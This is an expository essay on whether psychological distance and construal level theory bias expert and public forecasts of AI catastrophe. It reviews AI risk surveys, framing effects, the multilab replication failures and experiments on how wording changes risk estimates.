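# Psychological distance and judgments of AI catastrophe

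## What psychological distance is and how AI catastrophe is surveyed

Psychological distance is how far an event feels from oneself, here and now. Psychologists distinguish distance in time, space, social relation and likelihood. An AI catastrophe, as surveys use the phrase, is a disaster in which advanced artificial intelligence kills a large part of humanity, causes human extinction or permanently takes control away from humanity. For most people, such an event is distant in all four ways. It may be decades away, it would mostly affect strangers in places they have never been, and nothing like it has ever happened. Many writers have inferred that people's estimates of the danger must therefore be distorted. They rely on a psychological theory called construal level theory and on a few surveys in which experts and ordinary people gave numerical estimates of AI risk.

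### The four distances and construal level

In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), Trope and Liberman say that people measure every distance from the self in the here and now. Ohio State University's *A Brief Introduction to Construal Level Theory* summarizes the four dimensions of distance as when, where, to whom and whether an event happens. The term "psychological" implies that the mind treats these different dimensions similarly. If that is right, moving an event ten years away should affect thinking in much the same way as moving it to another continent.

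Likelihood is the least intuitive of the four kinds of distance. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfire, uses a definition that covers both real versus imagined and probable versus improbable. An AI takeover in a novel is distant because it is imagined, while a real one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening is distant because it is improbable.

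Construal level is how abstractly or concretely a person represents an event. People think of an event's purpose and gist at a high level, and of its steps and details at a low level. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about well-dressed people and the celebration of a couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. Similarly, someone who imagines losing control of an AI system in 2100 may think only "machines end up in charge," while someone who imagines it happening next month at the local hospital will probably wonder which system failed, who had the password, and whether the staff could still read the patients' charts.

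Construal level theory says that distance itself makes people think more abstractly. Calderon and colleagues call this the direct effect and distinguish it from the "downstream" effects the theory also predicts, in which more abstract thinking changes what people judge, choose or do. The claim about AI risk concerns a downstream effect.

A question about AI catastrophe can vary each distance on its own:

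| Distance | Nearer version | Farther version |
|---|---|---|
| Time | AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 |
| Space | It begins in the respondent's own country | It begins on another continent |
| Social relation | It kills members of my family | It kills most of humanity |
| Likelihood | The question presents it as likely | The question presents it as a remote possibility |

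In most of these pairs, however, the nearer and farther versions describe different events, so the answers should differ somewhat under the rules of probability alone. Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 cannot be lower than the probability for 2030. Extinction would kill a respondent's family along with everyone else, so the chance that AI kills the family must be at least as large as the chance that it kills everyone. A respondent who gives a higher number for 2100 than for 2030 is therefore reasoning correctly, and the difference is not evidence about the effects of distance. To isolate distance, a researcher has to hold the event fixed and change only how near it feels, for instance by having everyone picture the same disaster, some from a relative's point of view and others from a stranger's.

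Likelihood poses a further difficulty because AI surveys usually ask respondents to estimate it. A researcher who describes a catastrophe as unlikely and then asks how probable it is has more or less given respondents the answer.

### Three sources of forecasts

The largest of the three is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round, which drew responses from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, a response rate of 15%. The preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which describes the methods more fully, adds that the group had 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 or an equivalent donation for taking part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the invitation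 gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about extinction would have less reason to opt in or out. These respondents know AI research, but forecasting is a different skill, and the $50 rewarded them for finishing the survey rather than for being right. The survey is especially useful for studying wording because AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of many questions. For example, some questions asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents gave the probability of HLMI by certain years, and half gave the years by which it would reach certain probabilities.

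The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used far fewer people and took far more of their time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions, and 80 were experts, including 32 on AI and others on nuclear, biological, climate or general existential risks. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, describes four stages in which participants revised their own forecasts, worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Participants gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers could not reward accuracy about 2100 in 2022, a problem that *Improving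 Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) attributes to "slow accuracy feedback". For dates after 2030 they therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other forecasters will say. Hadshar grants that it is not established whether this also rewards accuracy in forecasts this long. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

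The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute began in June 2025, surveys the same people every month and is due to run through 2028. It has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies, plus 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population. Because the panel stays largely the same, a shift in its forecasts is more likely to reflect changed minds than a change in who answered. Most questions have fixed dates, commonly 2030 and 2040, and definitions precise enough to score. The first three waves covered AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption, so LEAP's early results were more about the development of advanced AI than about catastrophe. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked each member what share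 of the panel would, in December 2030, pick each description as the closest match. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, then changed the wording after readers objected. Just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote isn't a 55% chance of winning, a forecast that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" isn't a 23% chance of rapid progress.

### What "bias" can mean before the event

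Calling forecasts of AI catastrophe biased most naturally means that they are consistently too high or too low. Checking this requires known outcomes. The usual standard is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain. The Forecasting Research Institute has done some checking of this kind. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Extinction by 2100 is a single event, so it can't provide the many cases needed to check calibration. If humanity survives to 2101, forecasts of 5% and 0.5% will both look reasonable, and no one could score them after an extinction.

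Incoherence, by contrast, can already be detected. A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. Someone who puts HLMI at 30% within ten years and 20% within twenty has made a mistake, regardless of when HLMI arrives. In the 2023 survey, 196 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time like this, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers as errors.

A framing effect is a subtler sort of incoherence, in which wording or format changes people's answers without changing the logical content of the question. The two formats for dating HLMI are an example. In the fixed-years format, respondents give the probability that HLMI will have arrived 10, 20 and 40 years from now. In the fixed-probabilities format, they give the number of years until that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone who thinks the probability will reach 50% in 20 years should report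 this in either format, but the fixed-years format gave systematically later dates. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs on average, which leaves the format as the likely cause. Because each respondent saw only one format, the contradiction is between the groups rather than within any one person's answers, and a survey that gave everyone the same format would have missed it.

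AI Impacts also split its respondents among three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One covered future AI advances in general, with no time limit. Another added "within the next 100 years". The third had no time limit but specified a cause, human inability to control the systems. These questions aren't equivalent, so the answers can differ and still be coherent, as long as neither of the narrower questions gets a higher probability than the broad one.

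Suppose a survey finds a framing effect in which half of the sample says 5%, the other half answers an equivalent question with 15%, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance. At least one group must be off by five points or more, since no number is closer than that to both 5 and 15. But a policymaker can't tell from the gap which group is off, or in which direction. The right figure could even be 1% or 40%. Averaging to 10% is a sensible hedge, but the errors may not cancel. Grace and colleagues give their two formats equal weight and say they don't know if one is more accurate. Even if the two formats produced the same answer, that wouldn't show the answer was right. A person who gives extinction a probability of zero for every date and in every format is coherent but may be badly wrong.

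### Reading the numbers

Survey reports summarise answers by the median or the mean, and the choice matters a lot for AI risk. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five people say 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%, because the one high answer raises the mean without changing the median. Real answers are skewed in about the same way. On the broadest of the three extinction questions in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. If each respondent's probabilities for separate routes to catastrophe add up correctly, the means for the routes will add up to the mean for the total, but the medians may not add up to the median for the total.

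Psychology experiments more often report a standardised effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals within a group vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If *d* is 0.8 and the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the group with the higher mean will score higher than a random person from the other group about 71% of the time. If *d* is 0.2, this falls to about 56%, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. When Calderon and colleagues repeated a well-known 1998 experiment on distance in time, they found a *d* of 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original.

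### Three links to test

The theory's explanation of how distance could distort estimates of AI catastrophe depends on two claims. The first is that distance makes people think more abstractly. Experimenters can test this claim about construal with everyday events, such as weddings, as well as with AI. The second is that distance changes people's judgments of how large a risk is. This could be true even if abstraction plays no part, because a nearby danger might be more frightening or better known.

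The remaining link, from question wording to survey results, does not depend on any theory of distance. Including a date, naming a cause, or asking for odds rather than percentages could change the results even if construal level theory were entirely false. In a real survey, this effect is easy to confuse with an effect of psychological distance, because wording that makes an event feel farther away often also changes the question's meaning.

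## Whether distance makes people think more abstractly

Construal level theory starts from the idea that an act's purpose tends to outlast its details, which makes the purpose a better guide to distant events. Someone who pictures locking the front door tomorrow knows which key they will use. By next year they may have moved or switched to a keypad, but locking the door will still protect the house. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply by the theory's proponents to a failed replication, states, "Higher-level constructs change less over distance." If people rely on whatever stays constant, they should represent distant events by purpose and gist.

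People may think abstractly about a distant AI catastrophe simply because they don't know the details. Nobody in 2026 can know which company's system might escape control in 2080, or what hardware it would run on. The theory of psychological distance makes a stronger prediction, that distance makes thinking more abstract even when people know the details equally well. Ordinary acts are a good way to test this because people know as much about locking a door next year as about locking it tomorrow. If they describe the act more abstractly when it is a year away, distance is the likely cause.

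### The Behavior Identification Form

The most widely used measure of abstraction in this research is the Behavior Identification Form (BIF), a questionnaire that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday activities, each with a concrete description of how a person does it and an abstract description of why. For "locking a door," the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house." For "taking a test," they are "answering questions" and "showing one's knowledge." Respondents pick the description they prefer for each activity, and their score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose.

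In 1998, Liberman and Trope gave 19 of these activities to 32 people. Some imagined doing them tomorrow and others next year. The people who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions, with a *d* of 0.92. Fujita and colleagues ran the same test with spatial distance in 2006. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine having moved to a new apartment, either just outside the city, under 3 miles away, or just outside Los Angeles, over 3,000 miles away. The students who imagined Los Angeles gave more abstract answers, with a *d* of 0.55.

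Both estimates were very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, was 0.18 to 1.66 for the experiment on time and 0.06 to 1.03 for the one on space.

### Large effects from small samples

In samples this small, an estimated effect generally has to be large to be statistically significant. With 32 people split evenly into two groups, the difference between the groups has to reach a *d* of about 0.72 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and with 68 people it has to reach about 0.48. If the true effect of time were 0.2, Liberman and Trope could have got a significant result only by overestimating it more than threefold. Journals also publish significant results more readily than null ones, so the effects reported in a literature of small studies will be exaggerated even if every researcher is honest.

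Experiments using the BIF also tended to find smaller effects when they had more participants. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (2021), list the earlier BIF experiments on distance that they knew of from outside their own lab. Four experiments with 26 to 68 participants found effects between 0.54 and 0.88. Darwent, with 150 participants, found 0.34. Bar-Anan, in an unpublished study with 897, found −0.18, a small effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Kane and colleagues' results are an exception, since their two comparisons of about 38 people each found 0.32 for future events and −0.31 for past ones.

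Soderberg and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction*, looked beyond the BIF and combined 310 effects from 125 studies. The average effect for each of the four distances was between 0.32 and 0.50, close to medium by the usual conventions. Many people base their confidence in the theory on this meta-analysis. But averaging doesn't correct inflated estimates, and Sánchez and colleagues, including Ledgerwood, who had worked on the meta-analysis, think the figure for time, about 0.50, is probably too high.

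The evidence on likelihood was especially thin. Only eight of the 310 effects involved it, and seven of those came from one 2006 paper by Wakslak and colleagues, whose experiments averaged 42 participants. *Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events* (2020), by Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, examined the published results using a p-curve, a test for selective reporting. When an effect is real, very low p-values should outnumber those just under the 0.05 threshold. All seven results in the analysis were significant, but only two had p-values below 0.025, the reverse of what a real effect should produce.

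Seven results are not many for a test like this, but the same team also repeated two of the 2006 experiments. In one, 115 people watched a video of a woman folding paper and drawing shapes on it. Half had been told they had a 95% chance of having to do the same task afterwards, and half a 5% chance. They pressed a key whenever one meaningful action ended and another began. According to the theory, people who think they are unlikely to do the task should divide the video into fewer, larger actions. They divided it into slightly more (*d* = −0.19), and in a Bayesian analysis, the data were over nine times more likely if the stated probability had no effect. The other replication, with 120 people and two tests of visual perception, also failed to reproduce the original result. The original experiments had used 20 and 34 people. Neither replication used the BIF, so the theory's problems are not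 limited to that questionnaire.

Maier and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Soderberg's data with a method that adjusts for publication bias and estimated that distance has almost no effect on abstraction. They also found far more positive results than studies of that size should produce. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a blog post that applies a different check for selective reporting, also finds no credible evidence for the effects.

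The same blog, Replication Index, however, criticizes the kind of method Maier and colleagues used. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis averages over many statistical models, including some that assume the true effect is exactly zero. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this can pull an estimate toward zero twice, once through the prior assumption about how large a real effect would be and again through the weight on the zero-effect models. That seems a fair reason not to treat Maier's result as proof of no effect. A large new experiment avoids the need to correct a biased set of studies, which statisticians can disagree about indefinitely.

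### The multilab replication

Calderon and colleagues published the final version of that experiment in 2026 as a registered report, meaning that reviewers assessed the plan before the team collected data. The team also registered its main analysis code in advance. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 labs in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people. The participants' median age was 20, and about two-thirds took part in a lab rather than online.

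The team's choice of experiments should, if anything, have favoured the theory. It excluded studies that had already failed to replicate or whose original effects were not all significant. It also pretested five measures of abstraction by directly asking people to imagine events in an abstract or a concrete way. Only the BIF worked as intended, and the effect on it was large (*d* = 1.42). A failure to find an effect of distance is therefore hard to explain by saying that the BIF can't detect abstraction at all.

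Each lab randomly assigned participants to one of four protocols and to a near or far version of it. The time protocol closely followed Liberman and Trope, and the space protocol closely followed Fujita and colleagues, with local cities replacing New York and Los Angeles. In Gothenburg, for example, the distant home was outside Kiruna, over 1,200 km away. No earlier experiment on social distance or likelihood passed the screening, so the team adapted the same design for those two protocols. A 24-year-old British woman in the social protocol might imagine the actions of Hannah, who was 26 and shared several of her interests, or of Paul, who was 44 and shared none. In the likelihood protocol, participants imagined helping a friend who would move only if he got a new job, and the chance of that was either 95% or 5%.

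| Distance | Near and far versions | Effect on abstraction, *d* (95% interval) | Extra abstract answers in the far version | Difference in felt distance, *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.32 out of 19 | 0.98 |
| Space | Home nearby; home in a distant city | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.11 out of 13 | 1.22 |
| Social relation | Similar person; dissimilar person | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | −1.39 out of 25 | 1.58 |
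| Likelihood | 95% chance; 5% chance | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 0.06 out of 9 | 1.98 |

The effect of time was in the predicted direction but only 9% as large as in 1998. On average, people who imagined next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. Of the 19 activities, five showed a clear effect in the predicted direction and another five showed a clear effect in the opposite direction. The intervals for the effects of space and likelihood included zero.

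The last column of the table comes from a manipulation check, in which people rated on a seven-point scale how close or distant something felt. They rated next year as more distant than tomorrow and Paul as more distant than Hannah, and both effects were large. People evidently recognised the distance, but it barely changed how abstractly they described an act.

Social distance produced the only sizeable effect on abstraction, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted, probably because of a flaw in the BIF. Before data collection, a reviewer had noticed that the abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer. For example, "securing the house" sounds more admirable than "putting a key in the lock." Calderon's team asked about 300 people to compare the paired descriptions, and they rated the abstract ones as more positive, with an average *d* of 0.75. If people describe someone like themselves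 in more flattering terms, they will choose more abstract descriptions for Hannah than for Paul even if distance has nothing to do with abstraction. When the team adjusted for how pleasant each description sounded, the social effect fell to a *d* of 0.006.

The same adjustment raised the effect of time to 0.12, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.19. This is probably the study's strongest evidence for the theory, since the interval is clearly above zero, but the effect is still very small.

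### How many people an experiment needs

The statistical power of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For two equal groups and the usual 5% significance level, the total number of people needed for 80% power is roughly

N ≈ 31.4 / *d*²

Because *d* is squared in the sample-size formula, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting an effect of 0.92 takes only about 40 people, so Liberman and Trope's sample would have been nearly adequate if their estimate had been right. Detecting the effects that Calderon and colleagues found would take 4,927 people for time, 18,682 for space, and 31,787 for likelihood.

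Every earlier experiment on distance and abstraction was much smaller than the multilab study. The median experiment had 70 participants, which would give it about a 5% chance of detecting the effect of time that the multilab study found. Significant results from such small studies were therefore mostly either larger effects that the multilab study missed or noise that journals published.

By the same calculation, researchers would need several thousand respondents to expect a clear answer on whether moving an AI scenario from next year to a later date makes people think more abstractly. This assumes the effect is about as large as it was for locking doors and painting rooms. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents, which would be too few even if all of them had been in a single two-group experiment on this question.

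### A random sample of the literature

The multilab study relied on two famous experiments and one questionnaire. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science in Budapest, describes a project that sampled the literature more broadly. The researchers randomly selected 20 published studies of distance and construal level and repeated each with 2.5 times as many participants as the original, for a total of 6,513. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, or a *d* below about 0.2.

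The 20 experiments averaged 326 people, and an experiment of that size would detect a true effect of 0.2 less than half the time. Some of the 19 failures could therefore be misses of a small but real effect. But if all 20 effects were real and about that size, around nine should have reached significance. The audit's results therefore fit very small effects much better than the medium ones in the 2015 meta-analysis. Random selection also makes it hard to argue that the researchers picked easy targets.

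### The defence

The theory's proponents replied to the replication in the same journal, in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argue that some participants were inattentive or answered in a language that wasn't their own, and that some translations lost the intended meaning. They also argue that manipulations were confusing, weak or mixed up with pleasantness, and that manipulation checks did not test the manipulations people had received. They reanalyse some of the data and report a new replication, and find an effect of time in both.

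Some independent evidence supports them. Sánchez and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 485 students at the University of California, Davis, and found a *d* of 0.276 for time, with an interval from 0.097 to 0.455. They did more than most researchers to make participants aware of the distance. Participants selected the date one day or one year ahead, spent a minute imagining their life at that time, and then filled in the BIF. The researchers excluded anyone who picked the wrong date or later misremembered the time frame.

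This result is closer to the multilab result than it looks, because the two intervals overlap between about 0.10 and 0.16, and a true effect in that range would fit both. The guided minute may also have made the effect larger. Sánchez's team designed the procedure to make next year vivid and tuned it in pilot studies. The final data were new, so the tuning didn't bias them, but most AI surveys use nothing like this procedure. A question that mentions 2100 in passing is much closer to the multilab study's brief instruction to think about next year than to a minute of guided imagination.

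Inattention is the easiest of the objections to check. In the protocol on time, 21.5% of participants could not correctly say when they had imagined the activities happening. If they were diluting a real effect, removing them should make it larger. When Calderon and colleagues removed them, the estimate stayed at 0.08, although the interval widened enough to include zero. Inattention also probably can't explain much, because about 70% of participants would have to have ignored the instruction entirely for an effect of 0.276 among attentive people to average out at 0.08. Some people who passed the check may still have skimmed the questionnaire, but it is hard to believe that so many did.

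The complaint about language is harder to settle. The standard questionnaire asked for nationality but not native language, so the team could not compare native speakers with everyone else. Labs had a second translator independently translate each version back into the original language, which catches gross errors but can miss changes of tone. The better evidence is that the effects did not differ detectably between countries or between the study's 15 languages, and results varied between labs by no more than chance would produce. More than a third of participants were in mainly English-speaking countries, where most would have needed no translation. If bad translations had hidden a large effect elsewhere, it should have appeared in those countries.

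The proponents are right that the manipulation checks were indirect. Each participant rated a distance from a protocol they had not taken part in, so that their earlier answers would not influence the ratings. As a result, no one reported how distant the activities felt while filling in the BIF. And when a researcher explains temporal distance and then asks whether next year feels close or distant, people may give the obvious answer without feeling much distance. Calderon's team found no sign that labs with stronger manipulation checks had larger effects on abstraction, but that comparison depends on the same indirect ratings.

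Even so, blaming weak manipulations is an awkward way to defend the original findings. Liberman and Trope used "tomorrow" and "next year" in 1998 and reported a *d* of 0.92. If those words are too weak to make people feel distance, something else must explain that result. A proponent can reasonably say that a stronger manipulation would have a larger effect, as Sánchez's experiment suggests, but this is a claim about future experiments and does little to support the old ones.

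The replication team itself had found the problem with pleasantness and adjusted for it. The adjustment removes the negative effect of social distance but does not produce a positive one.

Another way to defend the theory is to build a better experiment. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* describes one that uses a more refined measure of abstraction and has the same people think about both near and distant events. Comparing people with themselves controls for some people generally describing things more abstractly than others, which makes small effects much easier to detect. The researchers found a significant effect of time. But people who see both versions may notice the contrast and guess what the experimenter expects. The effect also might not carry over to most AI surveys, where people have no reason to compare a near version of a catastrophe with a far one.

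The two sides are fairly close on time. The replication found a small effect in the predicted direction, and the proponents' reanalysis and new study both concern time. The two sides disagree mainly about how large the effect is and whether it extends to space, social relation and likelihood, as a general theory of psychological distance requires. Calderon and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

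A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises points about design and measurement, but it focuses more on how psychologists should revise theories as evidence accumulates. It declines to call the replication a success or a failure for this theory. That is sensible if the goal is to improve the theory, but for anyone using it to correct forecasts of AI catastrophe, the size of the effect matters more than whether some version of the theory survives.

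### What a user of the theory can still assume

People do seem to feel distance strongly, even allowing for the weakness of the manipulation checks. Time probably has an effect on abstraction as measured by the BIF, probably of around 0.1, but there is no good evidence of an effect for the other three distances. The BIF covers only the difference between thinking about how something is done and why. According to the theory, distance also leads people to use broader categories and to attend to wholes rather than parts, but the multilab study did not test those claims. It also did not test catastrophes or dates decades away. The effect could be stronger in those cases, but that would need to be demonstrated.

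A weak effect of distance on abstraction limits how much the theory can explain about judgment. If distance changes a judgment only by making people think more abstractly, its effect on the judgment is roughly its effect on abstraction multiplied by the effect of abstraction on the judgment. The adjusted estimate for time is 0.12. Suppose, generously, that a change of one standard deviation in abstraction moves people's estimates of AI risk by half a standard deviation. Changing the date from tomorrow to next year would then move those estimates by 0.06 standard deviations, which few surveys could detect. Calderon and colleagues similarly ask how such small direct effects could account for the large published effects on judgment and choice. Either many of those published effects are inflated too, or distance affects judgment mostly through something other than abstraction.

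## Whether a risk that feels nearer is judged greater

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, each argued that people think about remote or enormous events differently from everyday ones, and misjudge them as a result. Only Hanson's argument depends on construal level theory.

### The near and far argument

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, starts from availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. He cites research in which flood-plain managers seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. Since nobody remembers a human extinction, people may underestimate the chance of one. Yudkowsky also thinks scale matters. The Second World War killed about 60 million people, and he suggests that 500 million deaths, or extinction, would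 trigger a "different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

Neither point depends on distance. People have no memory of an unprecedented flood, whether it comes next week or next century, and extinction is just as large in 2030 as in 2100. Availability can also raise estimates. Yudkowsky describes a study in which people greatly overestimated rare causes of death, and a follow-up in which their errors closely tracked newspaper coverage. He also complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. An AI catastrophe has no precedent but has appeared in many films, so availability could make people overestimate the risk.

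Hanson's argument depends on distance. *Abstract/Distant Future Bias* (Hanson, 2008), a blog post about a new review of construal level theory, contrasts two ways of thinking that he later called near and far. His later *Near-Far Summary*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, treats these terms as another name for the theory. In near mode people notice details, practical obstacles and the quirks of those around them, while in far mode they rely on trends, broad theories and core values. Hanson infers that people will be overconfident about the distant future and will expect a global conflict with a united, alien enemy. An AI takeover fits that description fairly well. He adds that a bias towards expecting something doesn't make it false.

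Some evidence supports the part about overconfidence. Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope (2006), in *Predicting the Near and Distant Future*, found that people were more confident in theory-based predictions about psychology experiments when the experiments were further in the future. But this confidence could push an AI forecast either way, making people too sure of disaster if their theory is that advanced AI will seek power, or too sure of safety if their theory is that technology always turns out fine.

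Hanson's account suggests that far mode, in which people think abstractly, makes them overestimate the likelihood of an AI takeover. Some psychologists have used the same theory to predict that abstract thinking makes events seem less likely. So even if we knew that a forecaster was thinking abstractly, we wouldn't know whether to adjust the forecast up or down.

| Premise | Does it need construal level theory? |
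|---|---|
| An AI catastrophe feels distant | No |
| People underrate disasters they have never experienced | No, availability is enough |
| People think differently about extinction because of its scale | No |
| Distance makes people think more abstractly | Yes, this is the theory's central claim |
| Abstract thinking makes an event seem less likely | Yes, as an extension of the theory |
| A danger that feels nearer seems more likely | No, fear or familiarity could be the cause |

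### Four outcomes

Suppose a man's daughter moves to a city on an earthquake fault. An earthquake there now feels closer to him, and he probably worries about it more. He may sign a petition for stricter building codes. But he has no reason to change his estimate of how likely one is, unless he learned something new about the fault when she moved.

How close a risk feels, how much people worry about it, how probable they think it is and how much they support action on it can change separately, although they are easily lumped together as "risk perception". A survey about AI would need a different question for each.

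| Outcome | Example question |
|---|---|
| Felt closeness | How easily can you picture an AI catastrophe affecting your own life? |
| Worry | How worried are you about an AI catastrophe? |
| Estimated probability | What is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050? |
| Support for action | Should the government spend more on preventing one? |

Only estimated probability is a forecast. Evidence about the other outcomes may matter a great deal to a campaigner, but it doesn't show that a forecast is distorted. For example, Yudkowsky supports his point about scale with an experiment on birds drowning in oil ponds. People would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Their concern didn't grow in proportion to the number of birds, but nobody asked them how likely the birds were to drown.

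### Abstract thinking and estimated probability

The most direct evidence on probability comes from Wakslak and Trope (2009), in *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates*. In a series of studies, they put people into an abstract or a concrete frame of mind and then asked how likely various events were. People in the abstract frame gave lower probabilities, even when the task that put them there had nothing to do with the events. The events were mostly harmless, such as a man called Jack finding a credit-card offer in his mail.

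Lermer, Streicher and colleagues (2016), in *Thinking Concretely Increases the Perceived Likelihood of Risks*, tested the same idea on causes of death with 93 students and alumni of a Bavarian university. One group named a broader category for each of 30 words, such as "plant" for "flower". Another group named an example of each, such as "rose", and a control group skipped the task. Everyone then estimated the chance that a person in Germany would die within a year from each of 12 causes, on a scale from 1 in 1 to 1 in 100 million.

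People who had named examples gave higher estimates than people who had named categories. When another 115 people estimated their own risk of dying, the differences mostly went the same way but were weaker. This counts as a conceptual replication of Wakslak and Trope, testing the same idea with different materials, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

For the third experiment, Lermer and colleagues recruited 85 risk managers at a reinsurance company. This time the abstract and concrete groups did not differ, and both mostly gave higher estimates than the control group. Lermer's team suggests that the abstract task failed because the managers found it puzzling, or that people who work with risk are harder to influence. Either could be right, but the main evidence that the task failed is that the predicted effect did not appear, which would also happen if the prediction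 were wrong. With fewer than 30 managers in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate difference.

Lermer's team also compared the estimates with official statistics. In the first experiment, people overestimated the rarest causes of death and underestimated the common ones. Concrete thinking raised estimates of both, so it made people more accurate about common causes and less accurate about rare ones. Among the managers, those who skipped the word task already matched the statistics for nearly all the rarest causes, and those who were led to think concretely did worse. Getting people to think concretely about an AI catastrophe may therefore raise their estimates, but there is no official statistic for checking whether the higher estimates are more accurate.

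Even if the effect is real, the explanation for it is doubtful. Wakslak and Trope argued that people usually think abstractly about unlikely events, and so come to treat abstract thinking as a sign that an event is unlikely. But Calderon and colleagues found almost no tendency to think more abstractly about unlikely events. Vrablicz (2021) didn't find one either in *What are the Odds?*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna.

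A simpler explanation is that concrete things are easier to picture. Vrablicz describes a 1985 experiment by Sherman and colleagues in which people thought they were more likely to catch a disease if they read about concrete symptoms, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, than if they read about abstract ones, such as a malfunctioning nervous system. Availability would predict the same result even if psychological distance had no effect.

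### "Every day" and "every year"

Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, tried to make health risks feel nearer by changing a single phrase. In the first of their three experiments, 46 undergraduates read an article about the risks of mononucleosis, a viral illness that spreads through kissing. Half read that these happened to a significant number of people "every day", and the other half read "every year". In the second, 64 undergraduates read a similar article about radiation from mobile phones. Participants then estimated the risk to themselves, their best friend and an average student, on a scale from 0 to 100.

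| Health risk | Wording | Self | Best friend | Average student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mononucleosis | Every day | 22.0 | 24.2 | 25.9 |
| Mononucleosis | Every year | 4.9 | 5.3 | 21.3 |
| Phone radiation | Every day | 67.9 | 70.5 | 71.9 |
| Phone radiation | Every year | 25.6 | 38.3 | 45.2 |

Changing one phrase had very large effects. For people's estimates of their own risk from phone radiation, the reported statistics imply an effect size (*d*) of about 1.7, roughly twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. The "every day" group also worried more about catching mononucleosis, with an average concern of 2.9 out of 7, compared with 1.8 in the "every year" group.

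The phrases "every day" and "every year" describe different risks. A reader who takes "a significant number" of people to mean about the same in both articles should conclude that the disease they catch "every day" is up to 365 times as common, so giving it a higher probability is good reasoning, whether or not it feels nearer.

Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, removed most of this ambiguity by giving real numbers. They asked 48 students in Australia to rate the risk from 11 causes of death, with deaths given per day or per year. Cancer, for example, kills "100 people every day" or "36,500 people every year". Each student saw both versions, a week apart. The yearly figures got higher ratings for all 11 causes, averaging 14.5 against 13.2 on a scale from 0 to 25, which is the opposite of what we would expect if "every day" made a danger feel nearer and therefore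 greater. Bonner and Newell attribute the result to people attending to the size of the number and neglecting the period it covers.

The students rated the risk to an average Australian rather than to themselves, so this wasn't an exact replication of Chandran and Menon's study, and there doesn't seem to be a direct one. But in this study, any effect of nearness was weaker than the effect of a bigger number.

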